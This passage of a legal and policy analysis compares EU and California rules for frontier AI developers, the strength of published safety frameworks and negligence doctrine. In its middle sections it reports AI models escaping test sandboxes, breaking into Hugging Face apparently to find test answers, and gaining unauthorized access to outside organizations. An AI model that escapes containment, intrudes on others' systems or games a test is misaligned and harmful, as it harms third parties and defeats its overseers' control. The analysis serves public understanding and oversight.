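Following the code is evidence of care, while following a harmonized standard would create a presumption of compliance. In either case, a developer may still have to do more than the list requires. Both concern how the regulator treats the developer, and EU product liability law separately governs claims by people injured by defective products.

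According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the code get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways. A company that uses its own methods has to persuade officials that each one is good enough, without an agreed text to cite. The AI Office also chairs a group of signatories that discusses how to apply the code consistently.

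The code contains one narrow presumption of its own. Measure 8.1 requires developers to assign responsibility for managing systemic risk, and the code presumes that a developer has done this if it meets four conditions, so far as they suit its risks. One is that the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or product development. This presumption is the part of the chapter most like a safe harbor, and it covers something outsiders can check fairly easily. Offering the same certainty to a developer that had run a fixed set of safety tests would be much riskier.

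A signatory that breaks a commitment loses its most convenient evidence of compliance with Article 55 and has to show that it met the duty some other way, but it does not automatically violate the article. Under SB 53, a California developer violates the law whenever it fails to follow its own framework. The EU approach should weaken the incentive to make vague promises, because an honest failure to keep a precise one is not itself an offense.

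### Objections from companies and civil society

The Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

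Kaplan's complaint has some basis in the safety chapter. Commitment 4 requires a developer to stop work if it finds a risk unacceptable, which Article 55 does not explicitly require. But a duty to mitigate risk would mean little if a developer could reduce a grave danger slightly and then release the model, so Commitment 4 is a reasonable reading of what the duty implies. A company that disagrees can decline to sign and make its case to the Commission.

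The complaint about uncertainty is harder to dismiss. Words such as "appropriate" and "adequate" appear throughout the chapter, as "reasonable" did in SB 1047. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, which leaves most of the judgment open.

The European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-society group, objected to a draft that made it optional to assess many risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination. The final version of the chapter tells developers to draw on examples of such risks when they search for systemic ones, but it doesn't include them among the four risks that every developer must assess. A developer can therefore consider discrimination, decide that it is not a systemic risk of its model, and analyze it no further.

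The Commission seems to expect developers to address more than the four named risks. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that, when enforcement began, the Commission named threats to fundamental rights among the dangers that providers of the most advanced models must address. If the AI Office keeps to that position, a developer that addressed only the four named risks could fall short of the Act. Recital (i) supports the same conclusion, since a developer that treats the minimum as all it has to do is not reading the code in light of its purpose.

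The public also learns less than the regulator under the code. Measure 10.2 requires developers to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and lets them remove sensitive commercial information. Outsiders may therefore struggle to tell whether the AI Office has demanded better safeguards, whereas SB 53 at least lets them compare frameworks.

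### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The AI Office can now request documents, evaluate models itself, demand corrective steps and issue fines. The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. A 1 in 100 chance of paying it is an expected loss of €6 million, well above the $2 million that monitoring cost in the earlier example. The penalties in SB 53 are too small to exceed that cost.

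The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to August 29. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation, and monitoring models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office.

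A request is a preliminary step and does not mean that a company has broken the law. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, writes that the AI Office was very cooperative until August and now expects companies either to have signed the code or to be complying in another way.

A recital in the July 2026 amendments says the Commission should give the AI Office enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise (Council of the EU, 2026), but a recital does not provide a budget. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser on testing, and a panel of 60 outside experts advises the Commission.

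The code's first difficult case may involve two of its signatories. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) relays a Euronews report that the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents in which their models broke into other organizations' computers. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three organizations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office reportedly found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin's outlet had not verified the report, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, has not named the recipients. She has said that the requests concern whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

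If the report is right, both companies faced close questioning even though they had signed the code. The incidents don't show whether the companies had followed it. A developer could have used sandboxes, as Appendix 4.4 recommends, and still had one fail. The AI Office would then have to decide whether the sandbox was good enough, and whether the developer should have treated the test itself as a source of systemic risk.

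Some lawyers argue that the AI Office has no authority over these incidents, because the Act exempts research and the models were being tested. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole lifecycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Article 55 supports her view, since it requires providers to mitigate risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. If the lawyers are right, the code's commitments about development would be only voluntary promises by signatories wherever the exemption applies. The AI Office does not appear to have announced any fine or finding of breach by early December 2026, so the question remains open.

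## What have AI developers done under these lists so far?

As legal deadlines approached, the largest AI developers published fuller safety frameworks but loosened many of their earlier promises. Researchers have studied the wording of these documents closely, but none of that research measures whether any model became safer as a result.

### How strong are the published frameworks?

Twelve companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 government summit in Seoul, before any law required them to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% if the framework ignored it to 100% if its treatment was exemplary. Frameworks scored lower for saying "we may consider" a measure than for saying "we will" take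 it.

Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision on each criterion from its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median, so the comparison of a young industry with much older ones only partly explains the low scores.

The gap was widest for governance, which covers who makes safety decisions and who checks them. Together, the best provisions would have earned 75%, while the median was 20%. In the SB 1047 debate, Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which safeguards worked. That could explain weak scores on estimating risk, but not why most of the frameworks named no executive in charge of risk, even though other industries have long had one.

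Every company scored 10% or less for having a way to discover kinds of risk that nobody had identified yet. The EU code requires open-ended testing, which almost no company had promised voluntarily.

These scores measure companies' promises. As Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, a company could score well for defining a danger threshold but set it so high that a dangerous model would not reach it. A company could also break its promise. xAI's framework committed it to sharing test results, but the company released Grok 4 without the usual report. An earlier draft of the framework had contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking. The final version, published in August 2025, left the thresholds out.

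The missing report would now violate SB 53, because a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. The law would not stop a company from deleting an inconvenient threshold. On this evidence, the list sets a minimum for disclosure and leaves the safety standard to the developer.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published a more recent rating, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and company survey responses up to June 3, 2026. Five of the companies also appear in the earlier study.

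| Developer | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Framework grade, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

The two rankings are similar, but neither independently confirms the other, because both assess frameworks under the same four headings. Both also rely mostly on what companies disclose. Mistral received an F for its framework although it signed the EU code, which lets signatories give the AI Office information that they don't publish. Outsiders can't tell from the grade whether Mistral's safety planning is poor or just unpublished.

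The index contains some evidence that the lists had an effect. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) and internal use, and Meta's has provisions on loss of control. Manipulation and loss of control are among the four risks that every signatory to the EU code must assess, and internal use is one of SB 53's ten topics. The companies might have added these subjects without the lists.

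But the institute also concluded that the fuller frameworks have "weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a release. The reviewers found no procedure at xAI connecting a breached threshold to a decision about releasing the model. Such gaps are roughly what one would expect when the law gives developers a list of topics to cover.

The law's effect is hard to separate from what companies were already doing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of legislation up to June 2026, found that the state proposals that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice, while more demanding ones failed. The same problem arose with Ontario's surgical checklist.

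### Did promises get weaker once they became binding?

A law that punishes developers for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to make vaguer ones. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) has the best data on whether this happened. It tracks 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers, and records whether each became stronger or weaker, disappeared, moved to another document or was new.

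About three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or moved them. Zhu counts the changes in each revision, so readers can add them up separately for the periods before and after SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026.

| | Six revisions before 2026 | Six revisions in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing commitments weakened, removed or moved | 113 | 117 |
| Existing commitments strengthened | 32 | 45 |
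| New commitments | 52 | 121 |

The share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them fell slightly after the law took effect, from 78% to 72%. Developers also added more than twice as many new commitments as before. But 57 of those came from a single revision by Meta, and the count for the South Korean company Naver is too high because only a summary of its earlier framework was public.

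So the data don't show whether SB 53 made promises vaguer. Companies knew by September 2025 that the law was coming and could have loosened their frameworks early, and six revisions on each side are too few to isolate the law's effect.

The counts also weight every commitment equally, so a company could appear to have improved if it added three minor reporting duties and dropped a promise to stop training a dangerous model. Language models did much of the coding, and no other person coded the commitments independently of Zhu, though recoding a sample with other models gave similar overall results.

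Zhu also checked whether readers could learn about each change from the developer's own explanation of the revision. They could not for 64% of material changes, although in about half of those cases the explanation at least mentioned the general kind of change. In one revision, Google DeepMind removed the numerical example from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, replacing a doubling of the 2020 to 2024 pace with a reference to "historical rates". In its announcement, the company said it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

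SB 53 requires developers to justify a material change, but not to list what they changed. Zhu proposes requiring that list too. This would take little work, since a marked-up copy of the old text would be enough, and auditors checking compliance with the current version could see which promises had been removed.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, in the largest revision that Zhu traced. The rewrite weakened, removed or moved 56 commitments, strengthened 4 and added 26. Anthropic had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

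The argument for this condition is that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful rivals keep going and the world may be no safer. That is plausible for a single company, but if two developers are level and each will pause only when well ahead, neither will pause, however dangerous their models become. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that measuring risk against competitors could let a whole industry weaken its standards.

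The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced competitors in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under terms everyone can verify. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that has begun to weaken before governments have built a durable replacement.

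Fear of SB 53's penalties does not explain Anthropic's decision well, because the pause pledge was in the company's older voluntary policy, not in the Frontier Compliance Framework it had published in December 2025 to meet the law's requirements. Anthropic says it endorsed SB 53 partly because the law leaves developers flexibility in how they implement their safety measures.

A company that keeps two documents can put the promises it expects the state to enforce in one and its wider ambitions in the other. This can benefit the public. Anthropic moved some commitments on security audits from its voluntary policy to its compliance framework. A promise may well be stronger in the document that California can enforce, although Zhu counts such moves as weakenings. Outsiders will struggle to follow these changes because Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of the compliance framework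 from the site that hosts it.

The American and European lists also differ in how far they limit a revision like this one. SB 53 let Anthropic drop the pledge and would at most have required it to explain why. The EU code, which Anthropic has signed, still commits it not to proceed with a model whose systemic risks it finds unacceptable, although Anthropic writes the criteria for deciding that. The code therefore preserved a minimum that the company's own policy no longer guaranteed.

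### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes the launch as the first that the company treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity under its own framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, but it applied the associated safeguards.

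The dispute was over which safeguards those were. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that when cyber risk was high, OpenAI's framework required protections against the model itself, such as measures to stop it from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The group claimed that OpenAI had released the model without them, according to Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026).

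OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the system card had clarified it. OpenAI read the framework as requiring the extra protections only if high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company had concluded from tests and the judgment of internal experts that the model lacked this ability.

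Critics disputed both parts of this reply. Nathan Calvin, by then at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not seem ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and was relying on proxy tests.

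OpenAI assumed that the model had high cyber capability, despite lacking definitive evidence, but concluded that it was not autonomous enough to trigger the extra protections, even though there was no definitive test of autonomy. OpenAI may have had good grounds for treating the two uncertainties differently, since the evidence about each ability could differ, but the choice determined which safeguards its framework required.

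Whether OpenAI violated SB 53 depends on whether its reading of its framework or the critics' reading is right, not on whether the release harmed anyone. The statute has no rule for interpreting an ambiguous framework. Because developers write their own frameworks, a court that accepted any plausible reading a developer offered would reward unclear drafting. A court would do better to ask how an outside expert would have understood the promise before the release.

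OpenAI could also have easily and lawfully added the autonomy condition to its framework before the release instead, and published a justification. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

The Attorney General's office told Fortune, which published Nolan's report, that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not say whether it was investigating. As of early December 2026, the office does not appear to have brought a case over the complaint.

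The complaint gives some support to the view that a list can set a useful minimum. Outsiders could make a precise accusation within days because OpenAI had published both its promise and its assessment of the model. But the dispute was about the meaning of a phrase, and SB 53 did not require anyone to decide whether releasing the model was reasonably safe. This is close to the box-ticking that critics object to, even if OpenAI sincerely believed its interpretation.

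### When the test environment fails

OpenAI faced a more serious test in July 2026. The company was measuring how well some of its models could hack, and had switched off their usual safety filters to get an accurate result. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the models escaped a sandbox whose only link to the outside was an internal service for fetching software. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to the hacking test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to the experiment.

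The EU code includes sandboxes among its default security measures, so OpenAI had a listed safeguard and it failed. An inspector who asked only whether the company used a sandbox would have ticked the box. But the code lists sandboxes as a way to stop a model from copying out its own weights, while the harm here came from a model attacking someone else. As a signatory, OpenAI also had to assess the risks of cyberattacks and loss of control. A regulator could use those broader commitments to ask whether the sandbox was good enough for a hacking test with the filters off.

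California's list does not mention sandboxes or the monitoring of models during tests. The closest of its ten topics is catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The statute doesn't require any particular containment or level of monitoring.

OpenAI has since asked California to fill part of this gap. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants SB 53 to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger protections against models that circumvent a developer's internal controls. These requests suggest OpenAI does not think the current law clearly requires either measure. The company also has a commercial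 reason to want the change, since a legal requirement would impose the same costs on its rivals.

Adding monitoring to the list would be sensible, but it would also show a weakness of lists, because the legislature would be requiring a safeguard only after its absence or poor performance had contributed to an attack. A general duty could have required monitoring earlier if the danger was foreseeable.

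Some evidence suggests that it was. According to KQED, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model escaped an isolated system in April after a researcher challenged it to, then found its own way to the wider internet. The day before OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack, it disclosed that a different model had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing website.

In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to three outside organizations during security tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributes the breaches to misconfigured evaluations, some dating back to April. If so, Anthropic had the right kind of safeguard but set it up badly.

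This case is the closest to the skipped checks in the Copenhagen operating room, but it is weak evidence of box-ticking, because people who take a safeguard seriously can still misconfigure it. Either way, someone could try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before each test. That would probably catch many misconfigurations but might miss an unknown flaw like the one OpenAI's models found, so a developer would also need to monitor the models and be able to stop them quickly.

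### What the state could do about it

KQED reports that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the attack. Most of the law's categories of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes another category, in which a model deceives its developer to subvert safety controls.

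That category excludes deception during an evaluation designed to bring it out. KQED reads the exclusion as covering OpenAI's test, which is debatable because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking and did not intend the models to escape. Even without the exclusion, the state might have had trouble applying the category, because it also requires a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

The outcome weakens the case that SB 53's list sets a minimum for what the authorities learn. OpenAI says it communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, and both OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their incidents. No other frontier developer had disclosed a similar failure when KQED published its report. The others may have had none, or they may have had some and not disclosed them, which the law probably allowed.

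California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta makes two claims, that OpenAI's testing created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's rights, and that the company violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither claim depends on whether OpenAI addressed the topics listed in SB 53, and news reports of the suit do not mention a claim under that statute.

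Bonta alleges that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack, because it knew the models were dangerous but tested them with too little supervision in a "flawed and exploitable" environment (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He also claims that the company missed or ignored earlier signs of models escaping, and that the attack was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

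A court may reject these allegations. Bonta will have to show more than a sandbox failure, since even a careful company can miss an unknown flaw. The allegation that OpenAI overlooked earlier escapes may matter more, because it concerns what the company knew and how it responded.

The suit nevertheless supports the view that a list should leave wider duties in force. SB 53 gave the state no obvious way to penalize a badly contained test unless OpenAI had also broken its framework, misled the public or failed to file a required report. Older, more general laws let Bonta challenge the quality of the testing. The case also counts against giving developers immunity for following a list. If having a sandbox had been enough to protect OpenAI, the state might have been unable to challenge the sandbox's quality.

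General laws have drawbacks too. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct he calls risky. If he wins, the order will come months or years after the attack and bind only OpenAI. Its rivals could learn from the order, but an amendment to SB 53 requiring developers to monitor their tests would apply to all of them at once.

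## Does completing the list defeat a negligence claim?

Completing the list usually does not defeat a negligence claim. In most American courts, a developer that has completed it can offer this as evidence of reasonable care, but a jury can still find the developer negligent for omitting a safeguard that was not on the list. Complying with a safety law usually helps a defendant less than violating one hurts it.

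The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of case law called Restatements, which courts often follow. Under Section 288C of its second Restatement of Torts, a safety standard in a statute or regulation is normally a minimum, written for ordinary situations. Section 16 of the *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010) keeps that rule and adds that nobody is negligent for omitting a precaution that a statute prohibits.

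Some states tell jurors this directly. In cases against product suppliers, New Mexico's uniform jury instruction *Ordinary care; evidence* says that compliance with government rules or industry codes is evidence of ordinary care, "but it is not conclusive".

American courts generally treat a list as a minimum, and compliance with it as evidence of care, even if the legislature has not mentioned negligence. The cumulative clauses in SB 1047 and SB 53 mostly confirm what courts would do anyway, but they make it harder for a developer to argue that its case is an exception.

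### When has compliance been enough?

There are exceptions. In *Ramirez v. Plough, Inc.* (1993), a California Supreme Court case, a mother gave her baby aspirin for what looked like a cold. He developed Reye's syndrome, a rare disease that left him blind and severely disabled. The packaging warned of the disease in English, but she could read only Spanish. The manufacturer knew that many of its customers were Hispanic and advertised to them in Spanish.

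The court held that the manufacturer did not have to add a Spanish warning. Federal regulators had specified what the warnings had to cover and often their exact words. They required English and only encouraged other languages. California's legislature had required foreign-language documents in many other settings, but not for these warnings. The court thought legislatures and agencies were better placed than courts to decide when a company must translate a warning.

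Compliance did not protect the building owners sued in *Myrick v. Mastagni* (2010), a California Court of Appeal case. The city of Paso Robles had ordered owners of old masonry buildings to strengthen them against earthquakes by a deadline it later extended to 2018. The owners of one 111-year-old building had an engineer's report that identified its weaknesses and included plans for fixing them, but they had not finished the work. In December 2003, part of the building collapsed in an earthquake and killed two women who worked there.

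The owners argued that they had no duty to strengthen the building before 2018. The jury found them negligent and awarded $1.9 million in total, and the appeal court upheld the verdict. The court said that a city council setting a deadline did not have the expertise of a federal agency regulating drugs. The ordinance was also meant to protect the public, and nothing in it discouraged owners from acting early.

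SB 53 looks much more like the earthquake ordinance than the aspirin rules. It does not specify how a developer must protect its model weights, and nothing in it discourages stronger protection. A developer would have a better argument if an expert agency had considered a particular safeguard and decided not to require it.

The more detailed a list is and the more expert its drafters are, the easier it is for a developer to argue that the drafters have already decided how much care is enough. A legislature that wants a detailed list to remain a minimum should therefore include a cumulative clause, which states that the listed duties add to those under other law.

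Geistfeld (2014), in *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*, reports that many legal scholars consider the rules connecting statutes to negligence claims a muddle. He attributes the confusion to a mistaken focus on each statute's purpose. The *Myrick* court relied heavily on the ordinance's purpose, so on his view part of its reasoning would need a different basis.

### What if no other company takes the precaution?

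A developer might argue in its defense that its rivals omitted the same safeguard. The leading American case on this argument is the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), which Learned Hand wrote 15 years before he wrote *Carroll Towing*.

In March 1928, the tugs *Hooper* and *Montrose* were each towing three coal barges from Virginia towards New York. They passed a sheltered anchorage in Delaware in fair weather, and a gale then sank the last barge in each tow. The weather bureau had broadcast a forecast of strengthening winds that evening, but neither crew heard it. The only radio receivers on board were the masters' personal sets, which did not work.

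Only one company on the coast supplied its tugs with receivers, so the owner could argue that it had done what most of the industry did. Hand rejected this defense, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Receivers were cheap and fairly reliable, and some operators already had them. He held that reasonable prudence usually matches common practice but that courts must decide what prudence requires.

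The case also involved a federal statute that set requirements for radio transmitters, which let a ship call for help, but not for receivers. Hand said the statute had no bearing on the case, because hearing a forecast is a different purpose from sending a distress call. Similarly, in a case about stolen weights, a frontier developer would gain little from saying it had carried out every required biological-weapons test.

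*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI. It argues that American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice, not merely common practice, so voluntary standards such as the US government standards institute's AI Risk Management Framework could already carry legal weight. A developer that ignored such a standard might have to explain why, even if its rivals had ignored it too.

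A developer that has completed the list is easier to call careless if it omitted a cheap, well-tested safeguard, such as a security control, than if it omitted a method that researchers still dispute.

### Does breaking a safety framework prove negligence?

Under a doctrine called *negligence per se*, a court can use a statute to decide what reasonable care required. If a driver hits a pedestrian while doing 90 miles per hour where the limit is 70, the pedestrian doesn't have to persuade a jury that 90 was too fast. The California Evidence Code's *Failure to Exercise Due Care* (2023), section 669, presumes that a person was careless if four conditions hold:

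1. The person violated a statute, ordinance or regulation of a public entity.
2. The violation caused death or injury to a person or property.
3. The harm resulted from the kind of event the law was designed to prevent.
4. The victim belonged to the class of people the law was designed to protect.

According to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se* (2025), the state's standard jury instruction, the jury normally decides the first two conditions and the judge decides the others. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing a good excuse. If the presumption fails, the jury must still decide from the rest of the evidence whether the defendant was negligent.

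Suppose a developer promises in its published framework that two employees will approve every copy of its model weights. The developer quietly drops the rule, and a thief copies the weights using one employee's password. SB 53 requires the developer to comply with its own framework, so it has violated a statute. A victim of the thief could argue that this violation meets the first condition.

The argument has several weaknesses. Courts adopt a statute's standard because, in Justice Traynor's words, a legislature has "generalized a standard from the experience of the community", a phrase the California Supreme Court quoted in the aspirin case. The company, not California's legislature, decided that two people should approve each copy, and another company could have promised less. The Judicial Council of California also notes that even a state agency can create a duty of care only if the legislature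 has properly given it that power, and a private company seems a less likely source of such a duty.

A vague promise creates a different problem for a claim of negligence per se. In a case about the spacing of guardrail posts on an apartment balcony, the New Mexico Supreme Court did not allow negligence per se where the law stated a duty only in general terms. A framework that promises "suitable" security has the same problem, because the jury would have to decide what was suitable, which is very close to deciding what was reasonable.

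The last two conditions depend on what SB 53 is for. In Open Casebook's *Week 2 Breach and violation of statute* extract, a California court held that a law against supplying tobacco to minors was not meant to prevent fires, so breaking it could not support a claim over a fire. A developer could argue that SB 53 is meant to inform the public, since one of its findings states an intent "to create more transparency". The victim could answer that it also mentions the security of model weights and defines catastrophic risk by deaths, serious injuries and property damage. That answer would be weaker if the thief had hurt only ten people, too few to meet the definition.

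The victim must also belong to the class of people the statute was meant to protect. In a 1950 case about an open shaft at a hotel, the California Supreme Court explained that many statutes protect the state or the community at large rather than any particular group. SB 53 is meant to protect the public as a whole, so a court might treat it as one of those statutes.

A court therefore seems more likely to treat the broken promise as evidence than to presume negligence from it. Under section 288B of the second Restatement, as quoted in Open Casebook's *Negligence Per Se and Res Ipsa Loquitur*, breaking a law that the court has not adopted as its standard may still be relevant evidence. The victim could tell the jury that the developer's own staff had thought two approvals necessary, and the developer could reply that it had promised more than reasonable care required.

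An honest mistake would also matter more in a negligence claim than under SB 53. The American Law Institute's rule excuses a violation if the person took reasonable care in trying to comply. If the approval software had failed despite careful testing, the developer might owe the state a penalty but have a good defense to the negligence claim.

### Does it matter that only the Attorney General can enforce the law?

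Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), so an injured person cannot collect them. But victims can already bring an ordinary negligence claim, and negligence per se is a presumption within that claim, not a separate kind of lawsuit.

Courts have long used criminal statutes as evidence in negligence cases, even though only prosecutors can enforce those statutes. This suggests that the Attorney General's exclusive power to enforce SB 53 should not stop victims from using it as evidence. The act's cumulative clause also preserves victims' existing rights and remedies.

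A developer could still argue that the legislature gave the Attorney General this power so that one official would decide which broken promises deserve punishment, and that thousands of private plaintiffs would undermine that arrangement. SB 53 does not explicitly address this argument, but the legislature has addressed a similar question about workplace safety rules. It amended the Labor Code in 1999, and the California Supreme Court held in 2004 that plaintiffs could use those rules to establish the standard of care in all negligence cases, according to the Judicial Council of California. A similar provision in SB 53 would have settled much of the argument.

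### The stolen weights

A hypothetical case shows how the different laws fit together. Suppose a developer has completed every item on the list that applies to it. It encrypts its model weights, restricts who can copy them and hires an outside team to attack its systems. Then one of its engineers writes a memo warning that a contractor's backup service can read the weights, a form of access that no list mentions. Removing that access would cost $300,000 a year. Managers read the memo and postpone the work.

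Thieves copy the weights through the backup service. They remove the model's safeguards and use it to help make a chemical weapon, which injures 200 people.

By the memo's estimates, there is a 1 in 50 chance each year of a theft by this route, and one theft in ten would lead to an attack causing about $500 million of harm. The expected harm is $1 million a year, so under the Hand formula the developer should have closed the route. If only one theft in 100 would lead to an attack, the expected harm falls to $100,000 a year and the fix would not be worth its cost. The memo is damaging evidence, but it doesn't automatically prove negligence.

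The memo does solve a common problem for plaintiffs. In *Howard v. Omni* (2012), the California Court of Appeal required someone suing a property owner to offer facts supporting an inference of carelessness, because speculation that a danger might have existed was not enough to reach trial. Without the memo, the victims might know only that someone had stolen the weights, which can happen to a careful company. A developer's lawyers may therefore prefer that engineers raise such concerns by telephone, which would make the company less safe.

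**Under SB 1047 as passed**, the Attorney General could have disputed that the developer had completed the list. The bill required "reasonable" cybersecurity protections that were appropriate to the risks, including attacks by sophisticated groups. A developer that left a known route to the weights unrepaired might have failed that test. If it passed, the catch-all duty to take other appropriate measures would have covered the flaw. The bill also counted harm that a developer's "storage" of a model had caused or materially enabled, so the developer could not have escaped liability by pointing out that it never gave the thieves access.

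Negligence per se would have added little to the injured people's own claims. To prove a violation of a duty to use reasonable protections, they would have had to prove that the protections were unreasonable, which an ordinary negligence claim already requires.

**Under SB 53**, leaving the backup service open was not a violation if the developer's framework described its security truthfully and the developer followed it. The theft would become a reportable incident once someone was hurt. The Attorney General would have a stronger case if, after managers read the memo, the developer had falsely announced that nobody outside the company could reach its weights. Managers who knew about the backup service could hardly claim to have made that statement in good faith.

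The victims would have to rely on California's ordinary negligence law, where the completed framework is evidence for the developer and the memo is evidence against it. This is close to *Myrick*, in which the owners of the building lost. They too had met the legal requirements that applied at the time and had an expert's written warning about the danger.

**Under the EU code**, the AI Office could argue that the developer had missed its Security Goal despite installing every default measure, if the kind of attackers the goal covers could have used the backup service. It could also rely directly on Article 55. Neither argument would win compensation for the 200 injured people, who would need to sue under national law.

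| | What a public authority could do | What injured people could do | Effect of having completed the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 as passed | Sue for failing to take reasonable or appropriate measures | Sue for negligence | Relevant to whether the developer took reasonable care, but not conclusive |
| SB 53 and California negligence law | Little under SB 53, unless the developer broke its framework, misled the public or failed to report | Sue for negligence | Probably ends the framework case, but is only evidence in the negligence case |
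| EU code and Article 55 | Investigate, order corrections and fine | Sue under national negligence or product liability law | Helps show compliance with the Act, but does not settle it |

### Product liability in the European Union

EU member states must put the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) into national law by December 9, 2026. The directive covers products that reach the market after that date and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

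Under European product liability law, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider relevant safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity, when they decide this. A court presumes a defect if the product fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm that occurred, but meeting every requirement does not create a presumption that the product is free of defects. Compliance therefore has much the same effect as in American negligence law, although the basic test is different.

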